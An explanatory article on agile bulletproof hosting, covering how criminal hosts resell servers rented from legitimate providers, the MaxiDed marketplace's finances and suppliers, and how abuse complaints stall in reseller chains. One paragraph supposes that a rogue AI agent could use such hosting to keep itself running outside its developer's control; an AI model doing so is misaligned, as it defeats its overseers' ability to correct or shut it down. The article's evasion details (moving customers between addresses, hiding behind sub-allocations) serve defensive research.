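# Bulletproof hosting resold from inside legitimate cloud and hosting providers, and whether rogue AI agents could use it

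## What is bulletproof hosting, and why did it move into ordinary providers?

Bulletproof hosting is the business of renting out internet servers, knowingly letting customers abuse them, and helping those customers stay online when someone complains. The customers run phishing pages, distribute malware, control networks of infected computers (botnets) or offer pirated films. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, emphasizes that a bulletproof host "knowingly and intentionally" markets and leases its infrastructure to cybercriminals. Many ordinary hosts have criminal customers too, but they don't want them, or at least remove them when they find out. An outsider often cannot tell a complicit host from one that is slow to act on complaints.

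Early bulletproof hosts ran their own networks. From the 2010s on, many gave these up and began renting servers from ordinary hosting and cloud companies to resell to criminals. They switched because of how internet addresses change hands and how defenders block them.

### What a hosting company rents

A hosting company rents out computers that it keeps in a data center. The cheapest product is shared hosting, in which many customers' websites sit on one machine. A virtual private server (VPS) is a share of a physical machine but behaves like a separate computer. A dedicated server is a whole physical machine for one customer, and costs the most.

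Bulletproof hosts sell the same products as ordinary hosts, but their prices also depend on what the customer plans to do. For *Under the Shadow of Sunshine*, Alrwais, Liao and colleagues surveyed underground forums and bought hosting from about a dozen bulletproof services in 2015 and 2016. Pirated media and dubious high-yield investment schemes were the easiest to find hosting for, at about $10 a month for a typical VPS. Hosting for malware, phishing or botnets ran from $30 to $800, and a VPS for a botnet averaged $250 a month. Few services would host child sexual abuse material or terrorist content. One seller quoted $650 for a dedicated server with protection against Spamhaus, a nonprofit that publishes influential lists of abusive addresses. The $250 botnet VPS need not be a better machine than the $10 one, because much of the difference pays for the host's tolerance and its help when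 complaints arrive.

### Addresses, networks and the records about them

Every server on the internet needs an IP address. In IPv4, the older and still common format, an address is a 32-bit number written as four numbers from 0 to 255. *The Internet Numbers Registry System* (Housley, Curran and colleagues, 2013) describes the hierarchy that distributes these addresses. At the top, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority gives large pools to five regional registries, including ARIN for North America and RIPE NCC for Europe and the Middle East. Regional registries allocate blocks to local registries, which are mostly internet and hosting providers. These providers assign parts of their blocks to customers, some of whom divide them again. The public records of who holds which block are called WHOIS.

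To see what happens at the bottom of the hierarchy, suppose that a company called Northfield Hosting holds the block 203.0.113.0/24, a range from the IETF's *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation* that no real company uses. The "/24" means that the first 24 of the 32 bits are fixed, which leaves 8 bits free, or 256 addresses. Northfield assigns 203.0.113.64/28, the sixteen addresses ending in 64 to 79, to a small reseller called Larkspur Servers. This is a sub-allocation, a block that a provider assigns to a customer or reseller out of its own larger block. Larkspur then rents a VPS at 203.0.113.70 to someone who wants to run a phishing site.

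A WHOIS lookup of 203.0.113.70 should show Larkspur, with Northfield as the holder of the larger block. The tenant will probably not appear, because a VPS needs only one address and the policy described in ARIN's *Which SWIP Type Is Right For You?* (2018) requires providers to register only customer assignments of a /29 (eight addresses) or larger. Larkspur's name is weak evidence, because the simplest kind of record, a "simple reassignment", holds a customer name that the provider types in as free text and the registry does not vet (ARIN, 2025). The provider can change or delete the entry whenever it wants. A customer that wants to pass addresses on to others under its own management needs a fuller record, a "reallocation", which requires an identifier and a signed agreement with ARIN. Even then, the original holder can take the block back at any time.

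Routing gives a second, less detailed view of the same address. The internet is made up of separately run networks. An autonomous system (AS) is a network, run by one operator and identified by a number, that announces to neighboring networks which addresses it can deliver traffic to. In the example, Northfield announces all 256 addresses under its own AS number. Larkspur has no AS and doesn't need one. To a distant network, traffic from the phishing site comes from Northfield, just like traffic from Northfield's honest customers.

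Someone who finds the phishing site has two usual remedies. One is an abuse complaint, which tells the provider that one of its addresses is being used for harm, in the hope that it will take the server down. The other is a blocklist, a published list of addresses, blocks or domain names that networks are advised to refuse. The person compiling the blocklist has to choose how much to list. Listing only 203.0.113.70 harms nobody else, but Larkspur can move its customer to 203.0.113.71 within minutes. Listing all sixteen of Larkspur's addresses prevents this, provided the WHOIS record is accurate enough to show where Larkspur's block begins and ends. Listing Northfield's whole AS is the surest option, but it would also cut off every legitimate business that rents from Northfield.

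### Hosts with their own networks

In the older model nobody faced that choice, because hardly any legitimate businesses shared the host's network. The host held its own address space, often ran its own autonomous system (AS) and sometimes owned the building. *CyberBunker 2.0* (Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld, 2021) calls such a host monolithic. Well-known examples are the Russian Business Network, McColo and the CyberBunker, which operated from a former NATO bunker in Germany until police seized it in 2019. The arrangement was attractive because complaints about a server went to the company that had knowingly rented it out, and that company could ignore them.

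Gathering the abuse in one place also made it easy to find and block. Spamhaus's Don't Route Or Peer (DROP) list names networks that it considers wholly controlled by professional spammers, and it recommends that large carriers discard all traffic from them. Stone-Gross, Kruegel and colleagues point out in *FIRE* that blocking a whole network, unlike listing single addresses, covers addresses that have not yet been used for abuse, so the host gains nothing by moving customers between its own addresses.

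Carriers could take the harsher step of disconnecting an abusive network, since even a network that runs its own autonomous system (AS) depends on others to carry its traffic. Investigators and operators had already made some use of this dependence when Shue, Kalafut and Gupta, in *Abnormally Malicious Autonomous Systems and their Internet Connectivity*, examined whether some ASes were safe havens for abuse. After reports exposed the US hosts McColo, Atrivo and 3FN in 2008 and 2009, reputable carriers soon dropped them. Stone-Gross and colleagues thought much of the hosts' business had likely resumed elsewhere, as the Russian Business Network's had, but they still saw a benefit in the time it took to rebuild.

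### Scoring whole networks

Exposing a rogue network by hand is slow, so researchers built systems to rank networks automatically. Their main difficulty was that one bad address proves very little, since it may belong to an innocent company whose server was hacked. Stone-Gross and colleagues separated the cases by how long malicious servers stayed online. A responsible provider usually cleans up within days, whereas a server in a rogue network may stay up for months. Their system, FIRE, tracked botnet control servers, phishing sites and servers that infect visitors' browsers with malware. It discarded phishing sites that disappeared within three days and botnet servers that disappeared within four. It had no cut-off for the malware servers, which seldom went offline quickly and which the researchers considered a direct sign of a rogue network.

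FIRE then scored each AS by adding up its remaining malicious addresses and multiplying the total by 2^(−s/4), where s is the network's size in blocks of 4,096 addresses. The multiplier shrinks as a network grows, since a large network will contain more compromised machines simply because of its size. The researchers had no list of known rogue networks to test the ranking against, so they looked for outside confirmation of the ten networks ranked worst on June 1, 2009. They found some for each network in other organizations' rankings or security researchers' blogs.

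BGP Ranking, from the Luxembourg incident-response center CIRCL, uses a simpler method. It divides the number of a network's addresses that appear on blocklists by the number of addresses the network announces, and gives each blocklist a weight (CIRCL, *BGP Ranking*, 2013).

Both methods have to wait for attacks to happen. Konte, Perdisci and Feamster (2015), in *ASwatch*, looked at routing instead. They reasoned that a criminal network under pressure would change carriers often and announce short-lived routes, and that these changes would be visible whatever its servers were doing. ASwatch detected up to 93% of known malicious ASes, with 5% false positives. Over nearly three years, it caught about 72% of the malicious ASes then observable, against about 34% for BGP Ranking, a comparison CIRCL publicized in *BGP Ranking used as key evaluation reference in an international academic paper*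 (2015). Konte and colleagues sensibly proposed ASwatch as a complement to other defenses, since there were tens of thousands of ASes, nearly all of them legitimate, and a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag thousands. The method also depends on carriers dropping criminal networks. The CyberBunker kept the same carriers from 2013 to 2019, and Kopp and colleagues found nothing in the routing records that would have exposed it.

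### Renting inside mixed networks

All three systems rate an AS as a whole, but a bulletproof host that rents servers from an ordinary provider has no AS of its own. If a host had its own network of 4,096 addresses, 20 of them persistently malicious, its BGP Ranking ratio would be about 0.5%, ignoring the weights. Its FIRE score would be 16.8, enough for fourth place in the June 2009 ranking. If the same 20 servers were inside an otherwise clean provider with 65,536 addresses, the ratio would fall to 0.03% and the FIRE score to 1.25, far below the tenth-ranked network's 10.6. The correction meant to keep a few compromised machines from counting heavily against a large provider therefore also hides the bulletproof host. ASwatch has even less evidence to use, because the provider's routes don't change when the reseller moves its customers.

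Dilution did not always keep a provider out of the rankings. LeaseWeb and OVH, two mainstream hosting companies, came seventh and tenth in FIRE's top ten. Alrwais and colleagues later named both among the prominent providers with reseller programs, through which small firms rent servers in bulk and sublet them. A high FIRE score may indicate criminal ties or gross negligence, but defenders were not going to block all of OVH to stop some of its customers. Blocking it would also have cut off the honest customers, so their presence protected the dishonest ones even when everyone knew about them.

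Alrwais and colleagues attribute the move to these pressures. Hosts with their own networks found their entire address space on blocklists and had trouble finding anyone to connect them, so many turned to reselling, mainly from cheaper providers. By their account, most of those providers were lenient or made little effort to look for abuse, rather than complicit. Kropotov, McArdle and Yarochkin, in *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting*, written for the security company Trend Micro, likewise found that a large number of bulletproof hosts own no servers or data centers. These hosts act as a marketplace, matching each customer to a legitimate provider likely to tolerate that customer's activities, and they deal with the complaints.

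Agile bulletproof hosting resells servers rented from many legitimate providers instead of running its own network. *Platforms in Everything*, by Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, studies MaxiDed, a large example that police took down in 2018. The company that owns a server can switch it off, and eventually it probably will, so the reseller cannot honestly promise that any given machine will last, only that it will get the customer running again somewhere else. Alrwais and colleagues say that such hosting is not truly bulletproof.

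The older model still exists. Kropotov and colleagues describe hosts with their own data centers as the better choice for systems that must stay up for a long time. Some hosts with their own address ranges have also learned to evade blocking quickly. According to CISA, a bulletproof host can get a new AS number from a registry in two to five business days and move its existing addresses to it, so filters on the old number no longer block them. But CISA also reports that these hosts increasingly resell infrastructure leased or stolen from legitimate companies, which may not know about it.

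### Where 30,000 blocklisted addresses sat in July 2016

When Alrwais and colleagues began their work, the evidence for a shift to reselling was "anecdotal." They first tried to measure the shift before building a classifier to pick out malicious sub-allocations. They took about 30,000 addresses blocklisted between July 10 and 12, 2016, from a commercial threat feed and looked each one up in WHOIS and BGP Ranking.

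Only 50 of the addresses, or 0.17%, belonged to an AS that the researchers classed as bulletproof. According to WHOIS records, 19.7% of all the addresses were in blocks that the provider had received directly and still managed, and 80.3% were in sub-allocations. Clients of the provider held and managed 43% of those sub-allocations. The researchers concluded that abuse of legitimate providers was pervasive, especially through blocks held by third parties.

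Only 0.17% of the addresses in the sample belonged to ASes in the bulletproof class. Anyone who relied on blocking those networks wholesale would have missed more than 99.8% of the addresses, no matter who was behind them.

The snapshot is a much weaker measure of bulletproof hosting. An address is blocklisted for what its machine did, and that machine may be a hacked web server or an office computer with a virus. Such machines are spread across ordinary networks, so they will turn up in sub-allocations even where no bulletproof host is involved. The 80.3% also needs a baseline. If four-fifths of all addresses in use were in sub-allocations, the blocklisted ones would be typical, and Alrwais and colleagues give no comparable figure for ordinary addresses. The 43% is more relevant because it concerns blocks run by someone other than the provider, but that operator could be a bulletproof reseller,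 an honest reseller with a bad tenant, or a firm that had neglected its updates.

The 0.17% figure is also partly due to a strict definition. An AS counted as bulletproof only if its score was at least the average among the 100 worst networks in BGP Ranking that day. Normally, fewer than 100 of the about 42,000 networks for which the researchers had collected scores can meet that threshold. A looser one would have classed more addresses as bulletproof, though probably not most of the sample. The count also covers only three days, so showing a move away from dedicated networks would require the same count from an earlier year, such as 2008.

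The researchers ran a second check on 95 address ranges from a Spamhaus list of blocks under criminal control. These ranges matched 164 blocks in WHOIS, all of which belonged to legitimate providers, and clients managed 73.7% of them. Spamhaus staff pick the ranges by hand, so they are more likely to be under criminal control than a random blocklisted address. However, the researchers used this list because it was the only one they knew of that covered such blocks, so it was likely to be biased toward their hypothesis.

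The researchers' own purchases provided the most direct evidence, and it was mixed. They spent $1,155 on 37 addresses from bulletproof hosts. The addresses fell into 21 sub-allocations, one of them Amazon's, but many traced back to directly allocated blocks or to bulletproof ASes, as the older model would predict. The safest reading is that in 2016 criminals could readily buy both kinds of hosting, and that defenses aimed at whole networks missed nearly all of the addresses then on blocklists. These numbers don't show how much of the trade had moved to reselling.

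AI safety researchers also have reason to study this market, because a rogue AI agent would need computers to run on. Such an agent is an AI system that acts in the world and keeps itself running outside the control of its developer or any responsible person. Agile bulletproof hosts already make money by keeping rented computers available to customers whom the machines' owners would remove.

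## How does a bulletproof host resell servers rented from legitimate companies?

Many small web hosts own no servers. They rent them from a larger company and resell them under their own brand, and most do so honestly. An agile bulletproof host does the same for customers the larger company would turn away. The company it rents from is its upstream provider. If two or more companies stand between a server's owner and the person using it, they form a reseller chain.

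### Reseller programs

Hosting companies encourage resale because it fills their data centers. Psychz Networks offers resellers discounts of up to 25% and charges no fee to join (*Dedicated server reseller hosting*, 2018). ServerHub, another ordinary host, gives a 20% discount to resellers with 50 to 99 servers and 30% to those with 250 or more. A reseller renting 50 ServerHub servers listed at $100 a month each would pay $4,000 a month instead of $5,000. It could charge its own customers the list price and have $1,000 a month left for its other costs.

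Those costs can be very low, because the reseller can rent software that lets one or two people run a hosting company. One popular program, WHMCS, signs up customers, bills them, sets up their servers and tracks support requests. Alrwais and colleagues found a bulletproof host using WHMCS, which cost $15 a month at the time of their research. A license for up to 250 clients now costs $34.95 a month, according to cPanel's *2026 WHMCS Store Pricing*.

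In return for the discount, the reseller deals with the customers. Psychz expects its resellers to handle billing, support and abuse complaints. NovoServe promises in its *Dedicated Server Reseller Program* to stay "silently in the background" while resellers build their brands. Akamai's *Resell services* makes the reseller accountable if a customer breaks Akamai's rules, and customers without their own Akamai accounts cannot contact its support staff. An honest reseller would want most of these terms, but they also mean that the provider may never deal with the person using its server and has to rely on the reseller to know who that is.

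A lot depends on how well the provider knows the reseller. In 2016 Alrwais and colleagues applied to the reseller programs of two companies, ColoCrossing and Voxility, on behalf of a hosting business whose owner did not exist. Both companies leased them servers within days, after verification that the researchers call minimal. ColoCrossing charged $79 a month for a server in the United States with a block of eight IP addresses, and Voxility charged $215 a month for one in Europe with sixteen. ColoCrossing registered its block in WHOIS as a reallocation, the fuller of ARIN's two kinds of customer record, so even that record can evidently name a company that exists only on paper.

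Two sign-ups at the cheaper end of the market in 2016 don't show how the whole industry behaved then, let alone now. *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting*, Arnold's (2025) analysis for Spamhaus, reports that some suppliers have become much more careful after waves of fraudulent sign-ups. The improvement is clearest among brokers that lease out blocks of addresses, although Arnold says addresses are still affordable and not hard to get.

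### One server's path through MaxiDed

Researchers usually see bulletproof hosting from outside, but MaxiDed is an exception. Dutch and Thai police seized its servers in May 2018 and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. Dutch investigators then gave Noroozian and colleagues access to its databases, which went back to January 2011.

MaxiDed was a company registered in Dominica. It seems to have begun as a small, ordinary host and started to advertise its tolerance of abuse in 2011. It had no autonomous system or address ranges of its own. Most of its bulletproof servers came from 14 outside merchants, who used its marketplace to offer servers belonging to legitimate hosting companies.

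Suppose Northfield Hosting, the invented provider from the earlier example, advertises a dedicated server for $90 a month. Without yet renting the server, a merchant copies its specifications into MaxiDed's shop and sets a price of $146, the median there for a dedicated server on which abuse was allowed. The merchant also selects the kinds of abuse it will accept from a list of twelve, which included file sharing, fake pharmacies and scanning the internet for targets.

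A customer pays money into a MaxiDed "wallet" and orders the server. MaxiDed keeps its 20% fee, which is $29.20, and the merchant gets $116.80. The merchant doesn't need to rent the machine from Northfield until then, and keeps $26.80 after paying the rent. One real listing promised delivery within 24 hours for a Linux server and 48 hours for a Windows one, which is enough time to rent the server after the order arrives.

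Northfield has sold a server to an ordinary-looking customer and may not know that the customer is a reseller. As far as Noroozian and colleagues could tell, most of MaxiDed's merchants had no reseller agreement with their providers. Many took their listings from the retail auction pages on which some hosts sell servers. A few did join reseller programs, which gave them discounts and let them import listings automatically. Stricter vetting of resellers would have inconvenienced those few but missed the merchants who bought servers as ordinary customers.

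MaxiDed's customers were never told that merchants existed. Merchants answered support requests about their own servers under MaxiDed's name.

Now suppose Northfield receives complaints and switches the server off after ten days. The customer gets no refund for the remaining 20 days, worth about $97, and everyone else has already been paid.

| Party | What it knows | What the shutdown costs it |
|---|---|---|
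| Northfield, the upstream provider | The merchant's account, and any complaints about the server | Future rent from that server |
| Merchant | The provider, the customer's support requests and the abuse it agreed to allow | Possibly its account at Northfield, in which case it needs another provider |
| MaxiDed | The merchant, the customer and the provider | Very little, and it can charge for setting up a replacement |
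| Customer | MaxiDed, and whatever WHOIS shows for the server's address | The unused rent, and the work of rebuilding |

The arrangement suited both MaxiDed and the merchants. MaxiDed found the customers and handled their payments, while the merchants took the risk of upsetting the hosting companies. MaxiDed also sold server packages of its own, but only 29 of them allowed abuse.

The platform itself was complicit, not just the merchants who sold through it. When one customer admitted to having run botnet control software on a server, the staff reinstalled the machine and had it running again within minutes. Botnet control was not among the twelve public categories, but a researcher who asked for it in a live chat before the takedown received links to suitable servers. Staff objected when customers abused servers sold for ordinary use, because they thought those customers should have bought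 the more expensive servers meant for abuse.

### 394 providers and two important merchants

Over seven years, the merchants and MaxiDed listed 56,113 different server packages, of which 14,931 openly allowed some form of abuse. Customers bought only 3,066 of those, in 9,439 orders. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that MaxiDed had enough servers to sell but too few customers.

The unsold listings are weaker evidence for this than the sales records, because advertisements are easy to copy and nobody knows how much abuse a provider will tolerate until someone rents the server. In the sales records, one leading merchant specialized in high-risk servers, and the researchers found no period when it had run out of them, even for the riskiest uses.

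Noroozian and colleagues used the addresses of the servers that the main merchants had sold to trace them to 394 upstream providers. Fifteen of these supplied half of the bulletproof servers, and 57 supplied 80%. The other 337 supplied the last fifth, or roughly five servers each in seven years. A hosting company that has to shut down one server every year or two has little reason to suspect that the same marketplace sold them all.

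Noroozian and colleagues don't expect that pressuring the top fifteen companies would have achieved much. The two leading merchants had only five of the fifteen in common, so neither seems to have needed any particular company, and hundreds of others were available.

The merchants were harder to replace than the providers. Two of them offered 89% of all the packages that allowed abuse. The paper's closing discussion attributes 94% of bulletproof sales to these two, but its detailed analysis attributes 70% to them and 94% to five sellers combined, including MaxiDed. The lower figure is probably right. Even at 70%, removing the pair would have hurt MaxiDed far more than losing any fifteen providers, but they only became visible once police had the database. The takedown may not have put them out of business either, since they could move their listings to another marketplace and had lost little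 besides the money MaxiDed owed them.

### What customers paid, and what they lost

The bulletproof host MaxiDed charged only moderately more for servers on which it allowed abuse. The median dedicated server cost $95 a month if abuse wasn't allowed and $146 if it was, or 54% more. For a VPS the prices were $25 and $35, or 40% more.

These percentages compare MaxiDed's bulletproof packages with its ordinary ones, which already included a markup, so they understate how much more a criminal paid than someone who rented directly from the provider. They also mostly reflect fairly mild abuse. Only about a fifth of the bulletproof packages allowed Xrumer, a program that posts spam links, and fewer than 3% allowed spoofing, or sending traffic with a forged source address, typically to knock a target offline. Packages that allowed spoofing had a median price of $174, about 3.5 times the $50 median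 for ordinary packages. Some of that gap may be due to better hardware, because the comparison pools virtual and dedicated servers.

This probably explains part of the difference from the average price of $250 a month that Alrwais and colleagues found for a botnet VPS. MaxiDed did not publicly list servers for botnets, so its price comparison has no category for them.

MaxiDed could also charge less because its customers bore the risk of losing a server. About 20% of its bulletproof servers went offline before the lease ended because of complaints, compared with 16% of its ordinary ones, some of which customers also abused. The rates are surprisingly close, but the riskier servers had less time to attract complaints, since customers typically rented an ordinary server for 91 days and one that allowed spoofing for 31.

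Customers protected themselves by taking short leases. If a provider shut down a spoofing server early, the customer typically lost six days of use, worth about $35 at the median price. Customers in a milder category, which covered chained VPNs and file-sharing servers, took 90-day leases and typically lost 28 days, worth about $51. Spoofing customers stood to lose less money even though their activity was much more likely to annoy a provider.

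Customers could pay MaxiDed for extra help, such as reinstalling a server after a takedown. In one case, it demanded a $300 "abuse fee" to switch a suspended server back on. The customer, who had told MaxiDed beforehand what the server was for, complained about the price.

### Was it a good business?

MaxiDed took in about $3.4 million from 2011 to May 2018. It paid $1.59 million to merchants and $1.53 million to the providers it rented from directly, which left about $280,000 before paying for staff, offices or equipment. It was losing money by 2017. These totals include its ordinary hosting, and 99% of the payments to providers were for servers that MaxiDed did not sell as bulletproof, so its revenue from bulletproof servers was considerably less than $3.4 million.

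MaxiDed's accounts understate its value to its owners, who also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that was a major hub for child sexual abuse material. DepFile rented its servers through MaxiDed and never paid, leaving a debt of about $399,000. Without that debt, MaxiDed's profit would have been about $680,000. If the fee was 20% throughout, the payments to merchants imply that MaxiDed earned about $397,000 in fees, so DepFile's unpaid bills cancelled out practically all of them. DepFile made a profit of nearly $4.4 million. Noroozian and colleagues speculate that MaxiDed was worth more to its owners as a source of cheap servers than as a business.

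They also suggest that, with margins this thin, a small increase in costs might make such a host unsustainable. That seems plausible for a reseller that depends on its hosting income. It would be a poor prediction for MaxiDed, which lost about $306,000 on paper in 2017 but kept operating while DepFile made $1.16 million that year.

Payment companies had more influence over MaxiDed at first. Its largest source of revenue was WebMoney, an online payment service, and Noroozian and colleagues think that cutting off MaxiDed's access to WebMoney would have worked in the early years. MaxiDed began having trouble using PayPal in 2015 and stopped using it in early 2018. By then it accepted bitcoin, which brought in $1.3 million overall, and eight other cryptocurrencies that it had added around the end of 2017.

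### Should it be called "bulletproof" at all?

Noroozian and colleagues think the term "bulletproof" has become misleading because it suggests that the host protects its customers from takedowns. MaxiDed mostly sold permission to abuse a server that someone else might shut down. If that happened, customers bore the loss, and they had to arrange their own backups. They propose the term "agile abuse enabler" instead, but keep "bulletproof" for continuity with earlier research.

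This is a fair description of MaxiDed's guarantee. Four out of five of its bulletproof servers lasted as long as customers had paid for, but mainly because the upstream providers left them alone. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *“Bulletproof” hosting providers* (2025) calls the word "bulletproof" "pure marketing" and says that these hosts are as vulnerable to disruption as any other.

However, the new name, "enabler", leaves out that MaxiDed helped customers survive complaints by giving them new addresses and rebuilding their servers, though it charged for some of this. It also doesn't distinguish hosting companies that help abusers deliberately from those that are only careless.

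The security company Recorded Future has adopted a similar term, "enabler", and uses it broadly. Its *Threat Activity Enablers* applies the label to hosts that call themselves bulletproof, hosts that answer complaints selectively so that they can plead ignorance, and sellers who do business only by email or chat. Many of these enablers control their own address space, and the paper identifies the worst by the concentration of malicious activity in the networks they announce. MaxiDed announced no network, so that ranking could not have included it.

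Sellers still use the word "bulletproof". In *A Bulletproof Business?*, Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric (2026) trained a classifier to find advertisements for criminal infrastructure in 1.1 million Telegram messages from January 2023 to March 2025. Of the 207,244 messages it identified, about 38% claimed resistance to complaints, police action or takedowns. A manual check found that roughly three-quarters of the messages the classifier had labeled "bulletproof" were labeled correctly. Customers evidently still want this promise, whether or not sellers can keep it. "Agile bulletproof hosting" is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the familiar word while making clear that the servers will move.

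### How typical was MaxiDed?

MaxiDed was unusually large even for its time. When police closed it, it was offering 2,921 packages that allowed abuse. Noroozian and colleagues compared it with five bulletproof hosts that Alrwais and colleagues had studied earlier and that still seemed to be operating. The largest of those offered 55. MaxiDed's records are therefore a good guide to what a big marketplace could do, but not to the finances of a one-person reseller.

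Renting from legitimate companies has clearly continued after MaxiDed. Arnold writes that most of the active bulletproof hosts Spamhaus tracks now obtain parts of their operation from separate companies through reseller schemes. But many of these hosts do more than resell rented servers. In Arnold's example, a host in the Netherlands owned some of its machines, kept them in another company's data center, leased its IP addresses from several brokers and used a disposable American shell company as its front. MaxiDed's merchants didn't need these arrangements because their providers supplied the machine, IP address and connection together.

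RedVDS is a closer match. It owned no data centers and rented servers from at least five hosting companies in the United States, Canada, Britain, France and the Netherlands, according to Microsoft's *Inside RedVDS* (2026). Its customers used them for phishing and payment fraud, and Microsoft links the service to about $40 million in reported losses in the United States since March 2025. RedVDS took cryptocurrency and said in its terms that it kept no logs of what customers did. Prices started at $24 a month, below the median for even an ordinary VPS at MaxiDed, partly because RedVDS ran unlicensed copies of Windows.

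MaxiDed's merchants generally resold a package as the provider had advertised it, but RedVDS created its own Windows servers on the hardware it rented. It used virtualization software, which lets one physical computer behave like several, and could create a new server in minutes by copying a master image. An upstream provider in this position has no record of the separate servers its customer has created on the rented machine.

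Large operators also spread their business unevenly over many providers. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) examined the service of a veteran host known as yalishanda, which hid customers' websites behind a changing set of front-end servers. In April 2026 these servers used 179 addresses at 19 hosting companies. One Russian company had 29 of the servers, while some of the others had just one. Yalishanda was also behind Media Land, a hosting company under American, British and Australian sanctions, so renting from others was only part of its business.

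There is less evidence that MaxiDed's marketplace of hidden merchants became the norm. Kropotov and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which hosts match customers with tolerant providers, but neither RedVDS nor yalishanda is known to have used such merchants. Intel 471 describes a market that has become more fragmented as the authorities pursue established hosts. One newcomer, reming, had allegedly been a reseller for yalishanda and started its own service after yalishanda's reported outage.

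The Telegram advertisements also suggest a crowded market. Ricaldi and colleagues counted 2,010 advertising accounts, and the ten busiest posted only 18% of the messages. But several accounts may belong to one seller, and several sellers may be offering the same host's servers. A reader of the advertisements can't tell, just as MaxiDed's customers saw one shop and didn't know that 14 merchants were behind it.

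## What happens to an abuse complaint in a chain of resellers?

Suppose a bank finds a copy of its login page at 203.0.113.70, the address from the earlier example. Some of its customers may already be typing their passwords into it. Northfield Hosting owns the server, Larkspur Servers rents it from Northfield, and a criminal rents a VPS on it from Larkspur. The bank knows only the page's domain name and IP address.

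### Who gets the complaint

The bank first looks up the IP address in WHOIS. If Northfield registered Larkspur's block as a reallocation, the record should include contact details for Larkspur. If Northfield made only a simple reassignment, the record gives Larkspur's name and street address but no email address, so the bank writes to Northfield.

Either way, Larkspur will probably end up handling the complaint, because providers often leave complaints to their resellers. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Technical Report* (Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Commission, recommends much the same order, with the hosting reseller acting first and then the provider. It recommends that the site's operator act before both if the site has been hacked. This order makes sense when the reseller is honest, because the people closest to a site can usually fix it with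 the least damage. But if Larkspur is a bulletproof host, the complaint goes to the criminal's business partner, who can warn the criminal.

Some hosts announce that they will forward abuse complaints to their clients. In a registry record created in May 2025, PQ Hosting, the parent company of the sanctioned host Stark Industries, told people reporting abuse that it would forward their emails "directly on to our client for handling." Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) reproduces the record.

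Forwarding a complaint to the customer is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing. Worldstream, a Dutch company that rents out servers it does not manage, may also contact the customer first and set a deadline (Worldstream, 2026). It normally has no access to what is on its customers' machines, so it can't delete a phishing page itself. But Worldstream says it may suspend or terminate the service if the customer does nothing, while PQ Hosting's notice mentioned no further step.

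### Where the time goes

The most detailed evidence of delay comes from a Dutch host that investigators raided in 2020. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) analyzes nine years of the host's internal records. Police, security companies and the media had all called the host bulletproof. It had its own data center, and resellers were frequent customers, so it was often in Northfield's position.

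The host received 1.3 million abuse reports, and the researchers could link only 2.6% of them to a message to the customer. Most reports concerned copyright, and excluding those raised the share to 9.7%. When the host contacted a customer, the median delay was 48 hours overall and 68 hours for the category that included phishing and malware.

When the customer was a reseller, someone still had to reach the person using the server. If Northfield and Larkspur each take 68 hours to pass on the bank's complaint, and Larkspur gives its customer a day to respond, the page stays up for 160 hours, nearly a week, even though no one refused to help. One reseller told the Dutch host, "we can't control every client, and we didn't notice all the recent reports."

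Recent figures from ordinary hosts are only somewhat better. Worldstream reports that it took a median of 48 hours to act on a notice in 2025. DataWeb Global's *DSA Transparency Report 2024* gives a median of six hours for scams and fraud. Both companies measured their own response times, and the medians leave out any complaints on which the host took no action. Worldstream acted on 1,642 of the 8,265 notices it received, or about a fifth.

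Whether 48 hours is fast enough depends on the abuse. The DNS Research Federation cites research showing that malicious domains last four to six hours on average. If so, a phishing campaign may be over before anyone at Northfield opens the email. The federation's own measurements cover companies that register and manage domain names, not hosts. These companies acted on 11% of reports within 24 hours in September 2024, and 21% in March 2025. A server that controls a botnet is a better target for complaints, because its operator wants to keep it for months.

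Who complains also matters. The Dutch host contacted the customer after 72% of phishing reports from Netcraft, a professional takedown service, but rarely after automated reports from individual server owners. The *Rapport de Transparence 2025* (2026) from Point de Contact, a specialist French hotline, gives a removal rate of 97% for illegal content the hotline reported to hosts and platforms, or 73% excluding the hosting company OVHcloud. These figures imply that OVHcloud received roughly nine in ten of the hotline's reports, so the 97% mostly reflects that company's behavior.

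### Five possible responses

A company in the chain can do five things with the bank's complaint.

| Response | What happens to the phishing page | What the bank can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | It stays up | No change |
| Forward it | It stays up until someone further down the chain acts | No change at first, perhaps an automatic reply |
| Suspend the address | It goes offline, but the customer keeps the account | The address stops responding |
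| Move the customer | It reappears at another address | The old address stops responding |
| End the contract | It goes offline until the customer finds another host | The address stops responding |

The last three look alike to the bank at first. If the bank checks only the address it reported, it may count a move as a successful takedown.

The Dutch host used all five. One of its mailboxes had a folder called "Ignore" containing 29,686 emails. From 2015 it required customers who streamed copyrighted material to put a takedown tool on their websites, so that copyright owners would complain directly to those customers. Complaints to the host fell sharply, which might have looked like an improvement to an outsider.

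It gave customers six hours to deal with a botnet control server and suspended those who did not react. After repeated complaints on behalf of the English Premier League, it offered to move a customer, asking for permission "to change the IP address of this server, more offshore."

Terminations were rare. Bijmans and colleagues found four, all for attacks that flood a target with traffic, which can also slow down the host's own network. In 2014 the host cut off a reseller and told it, "You're offering bulletproof hosting to your customers." The reseller objected, and after some discussion the host reinstated the reseller.

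### Moving the customer

A website can keep its domain name when it moves to another server. Once the files are on the new server, someone changes the domain's DNS record to the new address, and visitors arrive there without noticing. The bank's complaint about 203.0.113.70 is now out of date, so the bank has to look up the new address and file another complaint.

Alrwais and colleagues saw this happen when they bought bulletproof hosting themselves. For three of their purchases, the hosts moved them to different address blocks when their addresses appeared on blocklists.

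The researchers then looked for similar moves in passive DNS, the stored records of which domain names pointed to which addresses. They tracked domains that moved between sub-allocations their software had classified as malicious. In the part of the data they processed, 1.6 million domains had moved at least once. On average, these domains passed through three such sub-allocations and lasted 6.7 months, or about ten weeks in each.

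Moving probably helps domains survive, as Alrwais and colleagues conclude, but the averages can't show how much, because a domain that lives longer also has more time to move. Of the domains in the detected blocks, 88% lasted a day on average, so most of these had little opportunity to move.

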